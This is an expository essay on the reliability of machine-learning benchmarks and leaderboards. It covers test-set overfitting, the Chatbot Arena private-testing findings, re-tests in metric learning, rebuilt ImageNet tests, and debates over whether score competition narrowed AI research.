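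Variants usually differ in quality too, so choosing the one with the highest score often does improve a system. Suppose the true accuracies of the 20 variants have a standard deviation of 0.3 point, and independent random errors in their scores have the same standard deviation. The top-scoring variant will score about 0.8 point above the average variant, and about half of that lead will be real.

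A careful team avoids the inflation by choosing a variant on separate validation data and scoring only that variant on the test set. Validation scores are also noisy, so the team may pick settings that do worse on new data than others it had already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such loss in about 60% of tuning runs. But ranking teams by their test scores selects on noisy results again. A record is the best of many published scores, so it is probably a little too high even if every team was careful, and a slightly better new method can fall short of it by bad luck.

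### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Companies have used this kind of selection on one of the most prominent leaderboards for language models. On Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023, anyone can submit a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The organizers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each model i has a skill βᵢ and beats model j with probability

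e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed records of two million of these contests. They found that the organizers let a few companies test many model variants privately and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in early 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

To measure the advantage of submitting several entries and publishing only the best score, researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the organizers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap. A company could have published the higher score and gained several places without changing its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored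 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Their margins of error also overlap slightly, so part of the difference may be noise.

It is less clear how much a company would gain from testing dozens of variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Their simulated variants also differ in skill, so some of the gain comes from finding a better model.

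Private testing also lets companies collect the prompts that users send to their models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. The model really did get better at the kind of question Arena users ask, but readers of the leaderboard may mistake this for an improvement in general quality.

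Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought Cohere's models were getting too few votes. That gives them a stake in the conclusion, though it doesn't explain why two identical models got different scores.

### Re-tests under equal conditions

Unequal comparisons, as well as random error, can produce false gains. In metric learning, they led to errors much larger than chance would produce. Papers in the years before 2020 often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods a decade old.

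Metric learning researchers usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet, and the choice of network strongly affects the results. On CUB200, a set of bird photos, the closest match ResNet50 found was the right species 48.7% of the time before any metric learning, against 41.1% for the older GoogleNet. One widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 for its own method, compared it with methods that used GoogleNet, and claimed a huge improvement. According to the code for a 2019 paper, freezing some of the network's settings during training added two points, but the paper did not mention this.

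Most papers also had no validation set. The researchers checked the test score at regular intervals during training and reported the highest one, a direct case of the selection described above. Some of their metrics were also poor. On one common measure of how well a method groups images, an untrained network scored 81.2 out of 100 on a set of product photos, because the set has about 20,000 categories and the measure gives higher scores on sets with many.

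The older methods, meanwhile, were tested poorly. The contrastive loss, from 2006, is a training rule that pulls matching pairs of images together and pushes other pairs apart. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of its low scores to a 2016 implementation that used half as many pairs as there were images in a batch. With a batch of 32 images, that code would use 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the method again.

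Musgrave and colleagues re-tested 13 training rules, plus one combination, with the same starting network, batch size, image processing and optimizer. They used half of each dataset's categories for training and validation and kept the other half for the test. For each method they tried 50 combinations of settings, judged by four-fold cross-validation, in which each quarter of the training categories serves in turn as validation data. They then trained the best combination ten times and averaged the results. These are some of the scores for how often the closest match was correct:

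| Method | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network, no metric learning | 51.1% | 46.9% | 50.7% |
| Contrastive loss (2006) | 68.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Triplet loss (2006) | 64.2% | 79.1% | 72.7% |
| ProxyNCA (2017) | 65.7% | 83.6% | 75.9% |
| CosFace (2018) | 67.3% | 85.5% | 75.8% |
| ArcFace (2019) | 67.5% | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| FastAP (2019) | 63.2% | 78.5% | 72.6% |

Between 2006 and 2019, results improved on two of the three datasets. CosFace beat the 2006 contrastive loss by 3.7 points on cars, and ArcFace beat it by 3.1 on products, both well beyond the margins of error. On birds, the contrastive loss still had the best score. Musgrave and colleagues are therefore slightly too harsh in calling the trend relatively flat, but the gains were far smaller than the papers claimed. Many papers had reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss,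 while CosFace's lead on cars is about 5%.

CosFace and ArcFace came from face recognition, although nothing about them applies only to faces. Metric learning researchers had consistently left methods from that field out of their comparisons, and so had overlooked two of the strongest available.

Liao and colleagues found similar faults recurring in many other areas when they reviewed 107 papers that had scrutinized evaluation in particular parts of machine learning. In recommender systems, a simple older method, carefully tuned, outperformed all the newer ones. In search, a non-neural method from 2004 was still better than every neural method developed through 2019. On tables of clinical data, logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, did as well as deep networks.

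Other gains were real but had a different cause from the one the paper gave. PPO, an algorithm for learning by trial and error, came with several small refinements, such as rescaling the rewards. These improved results more than switching from its predecessor to PPO did, although PPO still performed better than its predecessor when both had the refinements or both lacked them.

This review shows that weak comparisons are widespread, but not how common they are, because its sources were mostly people looking for faults, and re-tests that confirm a subfield's published results may be harder to publish. It also doesn't follow that half, or any other particular share, of reported gains is false.

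### Cho's test of leaderboard chasing

In *Reality Checks*, a 2025 talk, Kyunghyun Cho of New York University proposed a way to tell whether competition for records has worked in a subfield. In Cho's ideal case, researchers agree on a few benchmarks, and each team starts with an idea it has good reason to believe before seeing any test scores. The team tunes its method on validation data, tests it, and publishes if it beats the record. If this works, properly measured accuracy should rise almost steadily with the date of the method. If it doesn't rise this way, and in metric learning it largely doesn't, leaderboard chasing has failed as a scientific method.

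Cho and his colleague Sungmin Cha applied it to continual learning, in which a system must learn a series of new tasks without getting worse at old ones. Researchers in that field had usually tuned their methods on the same tasks they later tested on, although the goal is to handle unseen tasks. Cha and Cho tuned existing methods on one set of tasks and tested them on another. Across several combinations of image datasets, they found no clear rise in accuracy over about ten years of methods. Instead, the methods clustered by how much computation or how many parameters they used. In a related setup, the newest method did worse than earlier ones, and Cho asked whether the field had needed only two papers.

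A steady rise in accuracy is a demanding criterion, and it misses some kinds of progress, such as a method that matches the record with a tenth of the computation. The re-tests show that years of record scores under one procedure did not carry over to a stricter procedure that is closer to the stated goal. This doesn't prove that the original scores were flukes, but it is arguably worse, because more test data would not have revealed the problem.

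Cho also describes machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned from a particular example. Researchers in this subfield have not settled on a metric. The ranking of methods changes dramatically with the metric, and papers that confirm their own hypothesis are easier to publish, so researchers have a reason to pick the metric that favors their method. When his team compared what the models compute before and after unlearning, most of the treated models were hardly distinguishable from the original on the examples they were supposed to forget.

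He credits competition on leaderboards with tremendous progress in machine learning and doesn't conclude that researchers should stop competing. He blames judging scientists by how many papers they publish, which encourages them to rush the choice of hypothesis and the tuning, and he includes himself among the guilty.

Many current leaderboards average scores over several tests, which adds another way for a record to mislead. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examined ten such benchmarks. In more than half of its comparisons between top models, the winner lacked at least one property that readers usually assume, such as a meaningful lead, an advantage on most tasks, or a lead that survives the removal of a single dataset. Suppose model A beats model B by 5 points on one dataset and loses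 by 0.3 points on each of nine others. A's average is 0.23 points higher, although B is better on nine of the ten datasets.

A model can fail one of these checks and still be the better choice for someone who cares about the average. Top models are also selected for their high scores, so one would expect their scores to be close and many leads to be narrow. The finding is therefore stronger evidence that SOTA claims are overstated than that the models have not improved. The position paper asks only for more modest language and does not call for extra experiments.

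### Rebuilt and private test sets

If most progress had come from fitting methods to particular test sets, models should do badly on new data of the same kind, and the newest models should lose the most accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, often tuning their models directly on the test images.

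They rebuilt the two test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet they took photos from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and paid online workers to select images under the original instructions. This gave them 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, on which they ran models from a decade of research. They split the difference between a model's old error rate, L_S, and its new one, L_S′, into three parts:

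L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_D is the model's expected error on data like the old test set, and L_D′ is its expected error on data like the new one. The first bracket is the effect of fitting to the old test images, the second is the effect of any systematic difference between the two sets, and the third is random error, which was too small to matter much.

All the models did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But their order hardly changed, as these ImageNet results illustrate:

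| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

On ImageNet, a model's accuracy on the new test was roughly 1.11 times its accuracy on the old one, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, it corresponded to about 1.7 points. If models had increasingly overfit the old test, later gains on it would have corresponded to smaller and smaller gains on the new one.

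The drop in accuracy seems to come mainly from slightly harder images. Recht and colleagues assembled two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of photos, changing only how many workers had to agree that an image belonged to its category. On the images with the most agreement, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test, and on the set closest to the original in agreement they scored about 12 points lower. That 14-point spread is about as large as the gap between the best and worst post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. A model's ImageNet score therefore doesn't reliably show how often it will be right on new photos, though it is a good guide to which of two models is better.

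The experiment would not detect one form of overfitting. If tuning on the test images had raised every model's score by about the same amount, the models' ranking would stay the same and the slope would not fall. Recht and colleagues note that only new data drawn at random from the original source could rule this out.

Organizers of contests on Kaggle, a machine learning contest website, randomly divide the test data into a public part, which determines the ranking during the contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. Participants can tune their methods to the public scores for months but don't get private scores until the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

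They looked most closely at 34 contests that used accuracy as the metric. In all but one, the public and private scores nearly matched across all submissions. The organizers of the exception confirmed that they had not split the data entirely at random. Among the top 10% of submissions, which participants had probably tuned the most, two more contests had substantial gaps. One had a public test set of 90 items, and the other had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In the other contests, the gaps were small even among the top submissions. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, with more than 24,000 submissions, public scores overstated private ones by about a point among the leaders. In a speech recognition contest of similar size, the private scores were higher.

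Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how large a gap would arise from dividing each submission's mistakes at random between the two parts of the test set. Real gaps exceeded this more often than expected, especially among the top-ranked submissions. But in contests with hundreds of thousands of test items or more, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Any overfitting typically came to less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

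A difference of less than a point suggests that reuse has not made test sets worthless, but it could still be larger than the 0.3 point by which a paper claims a record. At the top of the ImageNet ranking, PNASNet's 0.4-point lead over NASNet disappeared on the new images, but 10,000 images are hardly enough to confirm or refute a lead that small. Both studies support the large trends but leave most small gains undecided.

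They also don't contradict the re-tests in metric learning, because a field's systems can steadily improve even when researchers attribute the gains to the wrong parts. Recht and colleagues tested whole models as released, including every trick and tuned setting, and found that the models that had scored higher really were better. Musgrave and colleagues varied only the ingredient that each paper had presented as its contribution, and found that it usually made little difference.

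### Why reuse did little damage

Liao and colleagues list other tests that remained reliable after long reuse, including MNIST and the Netflix Prize data. The results surprised researchers, who had expected reuse to do more harm. However, most of the evidence concerns sorting items into categories and may not apply to predicting quantities.

One possible explanation involves the Ladder, an algorithm Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for contests. According to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), the Ladder reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a statistically significant margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Participants can't learn from tiny fluctuations, so they can submit many times without fitting their methods to the test data. Researchers may follow a similar rule without meaning to. If they build only on results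 that clearly beat the record, little information about the particular test items influences later methods.

Another possible explanation is that the models are similar. When models make mostly the same mistakes, researchers have fewer chances to pick one that happens to suit the test images. Recht and colleagues considered both explanations and found little evidence for preferring one over the other.

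If either is right, some of the habits that critics blame for narrowing also kept the benchmarks reliable. Ignoring papers that don't beat the record and working on variations of one method would both protect a test set. Researchers who tried many very different methods might make a test set unreliable sooner, though none of these studies tested that directly.

In an essay on benchmarks published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts the usual complaints but argues that benchmarks worked because rankings carry over to new data even when scores don't. His most striking example is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet period from scratch on ImageNot, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. If a ranking holds on data that different,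 the competition on ImageNet must have selected for something more general than success on its particular images.

Hardt doesn't extend this defense to current language models. Developers train these models on huge collections of internet text, so one model may rank higher because its training data included more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. Averaging over many tasks causes a separate problem, because on some popular benchmarks, adding weak models can change the order of the best models. The ImageNet evidence therefore supports the older image contests much better than today's leaderboards.

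### Better numbers and less insight

The case for small gains is that most of science consists of them. Historians of science call patient work within an accepted framework "normal science," and few of its results look impressive alone. In the ImageNet ranking, PNASNet in first place leads AlexNet in 64th by 26.4 points, or about 0.4 point per place. Most neighbors in the ranking are too close to tell apart with confidence, but the gap between AlexNet and PNASNet is beyond doubt, and it grew to 28.2 points on the new images. Some of the small steps between them were probably flukes, but the real improvements accumulated because later models kept them.

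This argument depends on each team starting from the best earlier method in its strongest form. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* cites a 2009 study of search research that found little real progress behind a decade of reported improvements, because papers kept comparing their methods with the same weak ones. Metric learning researchers made the same mistake. ImageNet researchers did better, though not perfectly. In 2018, researchers added training tricks to ResNet-50, an older network, and raised its accuracy by four points. According to Liao and colleagues, this put it ahead of newer networks that had supposedly improved on it.

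Lipton and Steinhardt mainly complain that papers don't establish why a method did better. Reviewers value technical novelty, so researchers describe a complicated new design even when the gain came from better tuning or cleaner data. For example, a series of papers credited improvements in language modeling to new network designs. In 2018 Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tuned old and new designs with equal care, and the best results came from the LSTM, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997.

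Researchers usually look for the cause of a gain with an ablation study, removing one component at a time and measuring the result. If a paper introduces three changes and gains 1 point, an ablation can show whether one change produced the whole gain. Without one, other teams may copy all three changes and build on the useless ones. Lipton and Steinhardt support their complaint with selected examples, including some from their own papers, and they only speculate that the problem is getting worse. Their examples show that respected researchers make these mistakes, but not how often.

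They also report a good objection from readers of their drafts. The breakthrough paper on ImageNet classification combined several techniques without ablation studies, and some of these later proved unnecessary. But the result was so important, and the experiments needed so much computing, that waiting for a cleaner paper might have hurt the field more than it helped. Researchers may make faster progress overall by publishing quickly, even if the papers are untidy and others have to sort out the causes later.

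That defense works best for large gains. When a new method beats the old one by 20 points, other teams can use it before anyone understands it. When it wins by 0.3 points, few people need the extra accuracy, and the paper is mostly valuable for explaining the difference. Such papers need ablation studies the most, and Lipton and Steinhardt estimate that meeting their standards often takes only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. Skipping that work can leave both a doubtful result and a false theory in the literature. Many metric learning papers explained at length why their new training rule was better, but some of those improvements disappeared when the methods were compared under equal conditions.

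## Whether score competition drives out unconventional methods

A gain that teaches readers very little can still earn its author a conference paper. Researchers who can advance by such gains have little reason to spend years on a method that may never work. Critics conclude that score competition drives out unconventional methods, and their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers' careers depend on beating the best published score.
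2. A new approach usually scores below the leading one at first.
3. Catching up takes longer than researchers can wait for their next job, grant or promotion.
4. Researchers therefore refine whatever already leads, and other methods lose the people who might have improved them.

### Why refinement is the safer choice

Suppose a researcher can spend five years on one of two projects. Refining the leading method has a 60% chance each year of raising the record by 0.5 points. A new approach produces nothing publishable for five years and then has a 30% chance of raising the record by 10 points.

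| | Refinement | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any gain after one year | 60% | 0% |
| Chance of any gain after three years | 94% | 0% |
| Chance of any gain after five years | 99% | 30% |
| Expected gain over five years | 1.5 points | 3 points |

On average, the new approach gains the field 3 points (0.3 × 10), twice the 1.5 points from refinement (5 × 0.6 × 0.5). But a researcher whose employer reviews results every year will choose refinement. Even after five years, a researcher who chose the new approach has a 70% chance of having no improvement to report.

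The preference for safe projects comes from frequent reviews that give credit for any record, however small, rather than from the benchmark itself. A researcher with a five-year contract and a reward proportional to the points gained would have more reason to try a new approach on the same benchmark. Yearly reviews could also push researchers toward safe projects in a field without benchmarks.

The new approach has the higher expected gain only if its chance of success is above 15%, and nobody knows that chance in advance. People with unusual ideas tend to overrate them, so some pressure to refine existing methods probably saves a field years of wasted work.

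A field also doesn't need many people to take the risk. If ten researchers each try a different new approach, and each has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. In a field of a hundred, the other ninety could refine the leading method. (If all ten approaches depend on the same missing ingredient, such as faster chips, they succeed or fail together and the chance stays near 30%.) So critics have to show that too few people work on other approaches, not just that most researchers refine the leading one.

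### How far careers depend on the record

The best evidence about motives comes from Koch and Peterson's interviews. An anonymous principal scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees at least some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. François Chollet, who helped develop Google's deep learning software, expected researchers to look for new directions only when the current approach stalled. He said this could take a while, because a few billion dollars more will always buy some improvement.

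Both were describing organizations that, unlike a doctoral student, can afford to buy improvement. The interviewees were also mostly prominent, and included well-known critics of deep learning. Their accounts explain how the incentive works but can't show how many researchers follow it.

Researchers do publish results below the record. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, analyzed about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks. They concluded that results below the best score were an important and useful part of research on these benchmarks, and recommended that conferences and contests consider technical innovation and the resources a method uses as well as scores. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that only records count, because a paper can trail on one benchmark and hold the record on another, and some low scores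 may belong to rival methods that researchers ran for comparison.

Reviewers also make exceptions. In 2014 a paper introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The paper explicitly made no claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026), a position paper by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues that accuses benchmark culture of discarding ideas too early, uses this story to argue that benchmarks can't measure the value of a new framework. The story is equally good evidence that the conference could recognize a new framework's value without a record score.

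Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also looked at who sets records. According to Ott and colleagues' summary, long-term collaborations between different kinds of institutions dominated both the record scores and the large jumps. AI Watch (2021), a European Commission service, describes these collaborations as groups that include both universities and companies, and adds that groups with a member from a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook were more likely to beat the record. The companies may have supplied the resources to set records, or chosen partners who were already setting them.

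*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that this concentration does harm. Record scores bring prestige, citations and public trust, and as competitive systems become more expensive, these rewards go increasingly to laboratories with industry funding. Smaller groups then have less influence over what the field studies. This can happen without anyone behaving badly, because each laboratory's decision to compete may be reasonable on its own. Branford and Kraft rely on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's theory of structural injustice. They argue that benchmarks may narrow research, but they do not measure whether this happens.

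The expense of competing for record scores could also encourage unconventional methods. If most university researchers have no chance at the record, they have less to lose by ignoring it and trying cheaper, stranger ideas. But this helps only if reviewers and funders accept work without a record score. Otherwise, these researchers will probably refine somebody else's model.

### Starting behind and catching up

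A leading method has years of work behind it. Lotfi and colleagues point out that researchers have already found its best settings, written its training software and fitted the usual evaluation procedures to it. Anyone with a new approach must redo much of this work before the two methods can be compared fairly.

They give machine translation as an example. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems, which derive translations from counts of matching phrases, remained ahead until about 2014. The paper on the LSTM network, also from 1997, gained citations slowly while the field favored support vector machines, which classify data by finding the boundary with the widest margin between categories. LSTMs later ran in voice assistants used by millions of people.

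Some approaches that won early were based on ideas that were already decades old. Hidden Markov models won DARPA's first speech contest in 1987, and a neural network won the ImageNet contest in 2012 by a wide margin. Both wins support the claim that a method needs a long time to overtake the leader.

The wait gets longer if the leader keeps improving. In the invented example, if other people's refinements raise the record by 2 points a year, then after five years a new approach that would have beaten the original record by 10 points only ties the current one. The field would have lost little accuracy, because refinement got it just as far.

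The famous cases are a biased sample because people remember the methods that eventually won. Nobody has a list of all the methods that lagged in 1997 because they were worse, so one can't tell how often continuing to work on a lagging method succeeds.

More patience may not have helped these methods win sooner, either. According to Koch and Peterson, LeNet, a 1989 image recognition network, had three hidden layers and about 10,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, had a nearly identical design with eight hidden layers and 60 million parameters. No funder in 1995 could have given a research group the machines to train a network 6,000 times as large. Lotfi and colleagues agree that neural translation succeeded once computing power, data and training methods had matured. For neural networks, having a small group continue the work may have mattered more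 than having many people work on it.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

By the early 2000s, neural networks were unfashionable and few researchers used them. They were hard to train, and there was no guarantee that training would find the best solution. Support vector machines and Bayesian models performed well and had more attractive theory behind them. A core group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept working on neural networks.

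Two developments outside the dispute changed the situation. In the late 2000s, Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips, designed for video games and film effects, could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. ImageNet gave researchers about 1.3 million labeled photos, far more than any earlier academic dataset. In the 2012 contest to recognize objects in such photos, the neural network AlexNet had an error rate more than 10 percentage points below any competitor's. Research on neural networks grew rapidly the following year.

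The return of neural networks is the best counterexample to the claim that benchmarks drive out unconventional methods, since a benchmark contest brought them back. A score can help an unfashionable method because people who dislike the method can't easily argue with the result. Under the slower judgment that Koch and Peterson call organic evaluation, neural networks would have had to win over reviewers who wanted proofs. In 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted a prize for a paper from ten years earlier. They recalled the conference's "rigor police", who had kept them honest about their theory, and compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that refusing methods that work better, just because no one yet understands them, is like looking for lost keys under a streetlight when you know you lost them elsewhere.

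Hardt calls ImageNet inseparable from the deep learning revolution. But he writes that the success of benchmarks is more an observation made in hindsight than a scientific lesson, and one such success can't establish a general rule.

The contest also came late in the history of neural networks. Research on them had to continue for years without winning results, and Lotfi and colleagues therefore argue that benchmarks benefited from ideas that other kinds of research had developed. They seem right about the chronology, but it is less clear that benchmarks put those ideas at risk, because neural network research survived 25 years of benchmarks.

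Neural networks came back after a new and much larger benchmark showed their advantage. On the smaller datasets of the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods had similar accuracy, but only neural networks could take full advantage of much more data and of graphics chips. If the field had kept competing only on its old datasets, this might have stayed hidden for longer. Concentrating research on a few datasets can therefore make it harder for a minority method to come back.

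### What happened to the other methods

Koch and Peterson found that publications on deep learning surged from 2013 while those on the other approaches they counted stayed level. They identified papers on each approach by keyword search and used a statistical model to estimate when its publication rate changed. Before 2013, popularity had shifted from decision trees and Bayesian networks in the 1980s and early 1990s to support vector machines from the mid-1990s and more flexible Bayesian models in the 2000s.

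On careers, these counts suggest that newcomers mostly chose deep learning, but they don't show that people abandoned projects they would otherwise have continued. A count can also stay flat despite turnover, for instance if older specialists carried on while hardly any students joined them.

The choice of venues probably makes the contrast look sharper than it is. Seven of the 14 venues in the count are conferences on vision or language, the two areas where deep learning advanced most. Researchers who continued with Bayesian methods could publish in statistics journals, which the count doesn't cover. Keywords also miss some mixed work, such as a paper that uses an older method as one part of a deep learning system.

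Koch and Peterson's explanation has become more careful. A University of Chicago page about Koch's project calls the move from peer review to benchmarking pivotal in the field's "collapse on deep learning". A revised version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, instead describes a symbiosis in which using deep learning made the field depend more on benchmarks, which in turn favored deep learning. Benchmarks reward accuracy, at which large neural networks excel, and these networks are so hard to understand that reviewers can't easily judge them by anything except their scores.

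This version fits the timing better, because benchmarks long predate the surge but could have amplified it once one method had a large lead in accuracy. One could test this by checking whether deep learning spread faster in subfields with strong benchmarks than in those without them. The published trend combines all 14 venues, so it can't be used for this comparison.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used a broader collection of 1.84 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. They picked out the AI papers and used software to sort the words of the abstracts into 750 topics, of which they kept 557. They then calculated several measures of diversity. One of them, the Rao–Stirling index, is

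D = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of topic i and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is larger if the two rarely appear in the same paper. Take three topics that are all at a distance of 1 from each other. If each has a third of the research, D is 0.67. If one has 98% and the others have 1% each, D is only 0.04. Another measure, named after the economist Martin Weitzman, uses only the distances and would be the same in both cases. The Rao–Stirling index therefore falls when one topic takes over most of the field, while Weitzman's measure depends on whether the different topics still exist at all.

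Klinger and colleagues conclude that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years, even as the field grew so fast that 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018. Lotfi and colleagues at one point cite the study for the stronger claim that AI research has come to focus on narrower themes.

Topics can also stay diverse while methods become less so. Topics associated with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, lost share, as did some statistical methods outside deep learning, while topics in security, robotics, and health and ethics gained. A field that applied deep learning to every subject could look diverse on a measure that counts subjects and methods together.

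Research involving companies was less diverse than academic research and more influential. It focused more on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and less on other AI methods, social consequences and uses in health. This fits the idea that industry narrowed the field, though companies could have preferred those methods even without a leaderboard.

Research also narrowed within deep learning. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two waves of narrowing. In the first, around 2015, neural networks displaced most other methods in vision and language. In the second, the transformer, a network design from a 2017 paper on translation, replaced the separate designs that researchers had used for images and text. By 2022, transformers held the top five places on ImageNet.

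In the second wave, the convolutional networks that had won in 2012 lost the lead within ten years to transformers, a design from another subfield. Competition for scores can therefore lead researchers to replace the leading method, contrary to the claim that they only refine it. But transformers are still neural networks that learn by backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and they run well on the same chips. Researchers could reuse most of the tools built for earlier networks, so the change took much less work than a move to an entirely different kind of AI would have.

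### Other explanations for the rise of deep learning

Deep learning may have taken over simply because it worked better. The 2012 result was far too large to be noise, and similar gains followed in speech, translation and games. If researchers change methods because they have learned which one works, the field becomes less varied for a good reason. But they were mainly comparing accuracy. The older methods often needed less data and were easier to explain, and more people might have kept working on them if the field had given those qualities more weight. Deep learning also did no better than logistic regression on tables of clinical data.

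Hardware is another possible explanation. Klinger and colleagues describe Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which an idea succeeds partly because it suits the machines, software and data that happen to be available. Many of the main ideas in deep learning date from the 1950s to the 1980s, but researchers couldn't use them on a large scale until the 2010s. Once neural networks had outperformed other methods on chips designed for games, money went into more chips, data and software for them, which extended their lead.

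Unsuitable hardware has probably held back spiking neural networks. Their artificial neurons respond only when their inputs change, as real neurons do, and use much less energy. Fishman and Hancox-Li say that researchers have known about these networks since the 1990s but rarely use them, largely because they run poorly on standard chips. Judging papers less by benchmark scores might have made little difference in this case.

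Fishman and Hancox-Li also mention a change whose neglect hardware can't explain. Real neurons transform each input before adding the inputs together, while artificial ones usually add first. Copying the biological order would often take a single line of code, but few people do it. They attribute this to the field's lack of interest in imitating biology. It is also possible that people tried it, saw no improvement and never wrote it up.

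Industry money is the remaining possible explanation for deep learning's rise. Google started a deep learning laboratory in 2011, Facebook opened its own in 2013, and Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion, according to Koch and Peterson. Google and Facebook also had enormous amounts of user data, which made deep learning especially useful to them. But much of this investment followed the 2012 contest, so it better explains why deep learning stayed dominant than why it took the lead.

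These causes are hard to separate because each strengthened the others. Graphics chips let a neural network win a benchmark contest, the win attracted companies, and their money paid for larger networks that set more records. The benchmark mattered because its results showed everyone at the same time where to invest. Without it, the same shift might have happened more slowly.

Research can also narrow without any benchmark. Klinger and colleagues review several economic models of how people choose what to work on. In one, researchers neglect a second-best technology even though society would benefit from keeping it as a reserve, because whoever maintains it can't collect most of that benefit. In another, competitors crowd into the areas that seem to promise the highest returns. In a third, firms race for short-term discoveries at the expense of more valuable long-term ones. A leaderboard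 would probably make the crowding worse by continuously showing which approach is ahead.

Koch and Peterson do not claim that the outcome was bad overall. They think no one can determine whether such a monoculture produces knowledge better or worse than ordinary basic research, and they acknowledge that this one brought the field closer to its original goal of general AI. The main argument for keeping other methods is that someone may need them later. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined deep learning with tree search, a much older technique for exploring possible moves. Its developers could do this because earlier researchers had kept improving tree search.

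Lotfi and colleagues accept that critics can't directly observe the loss of methods that researchers never developed. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will turn out to be essential. The comparison is reasonable but favors their side, since biologists can often establish that a species has disappeared, while the older approaches to AI had not disappeared by 2018.

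### Deceptive objectives

Even without career pressure, a patient researcher who cared only about the final result could go wrong by always choosing the method with the higher score. This can happen when the score is a deceptive objective, meaning that steadily improving it leads away from the best solution. For example, a finger trap is a woven tube that tightens when you pull, so you have to push your fingers together before you can get them out. Someone who judged every move by how far apart their fingers were would never escape.

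In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested the idea with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm started with simple networks, copied the ones with the highest scores, randomly changed the copies, and repeated the process for up to 250,000 trials.

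In one version, a robot's score depended on how close to the goal it finished. In another, the algorithm ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing where few others had finished before. This novelty score was the average distance from the robot's final position x to the k nearest final positions μᵢ of other robots, both current ones and an archive of earlier ones:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

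As a control, Lehman and Stanley also ran a version that gave out scores at random. These are the numbers of runs in which a robot reached the goal:

| Maze | Closeness to goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
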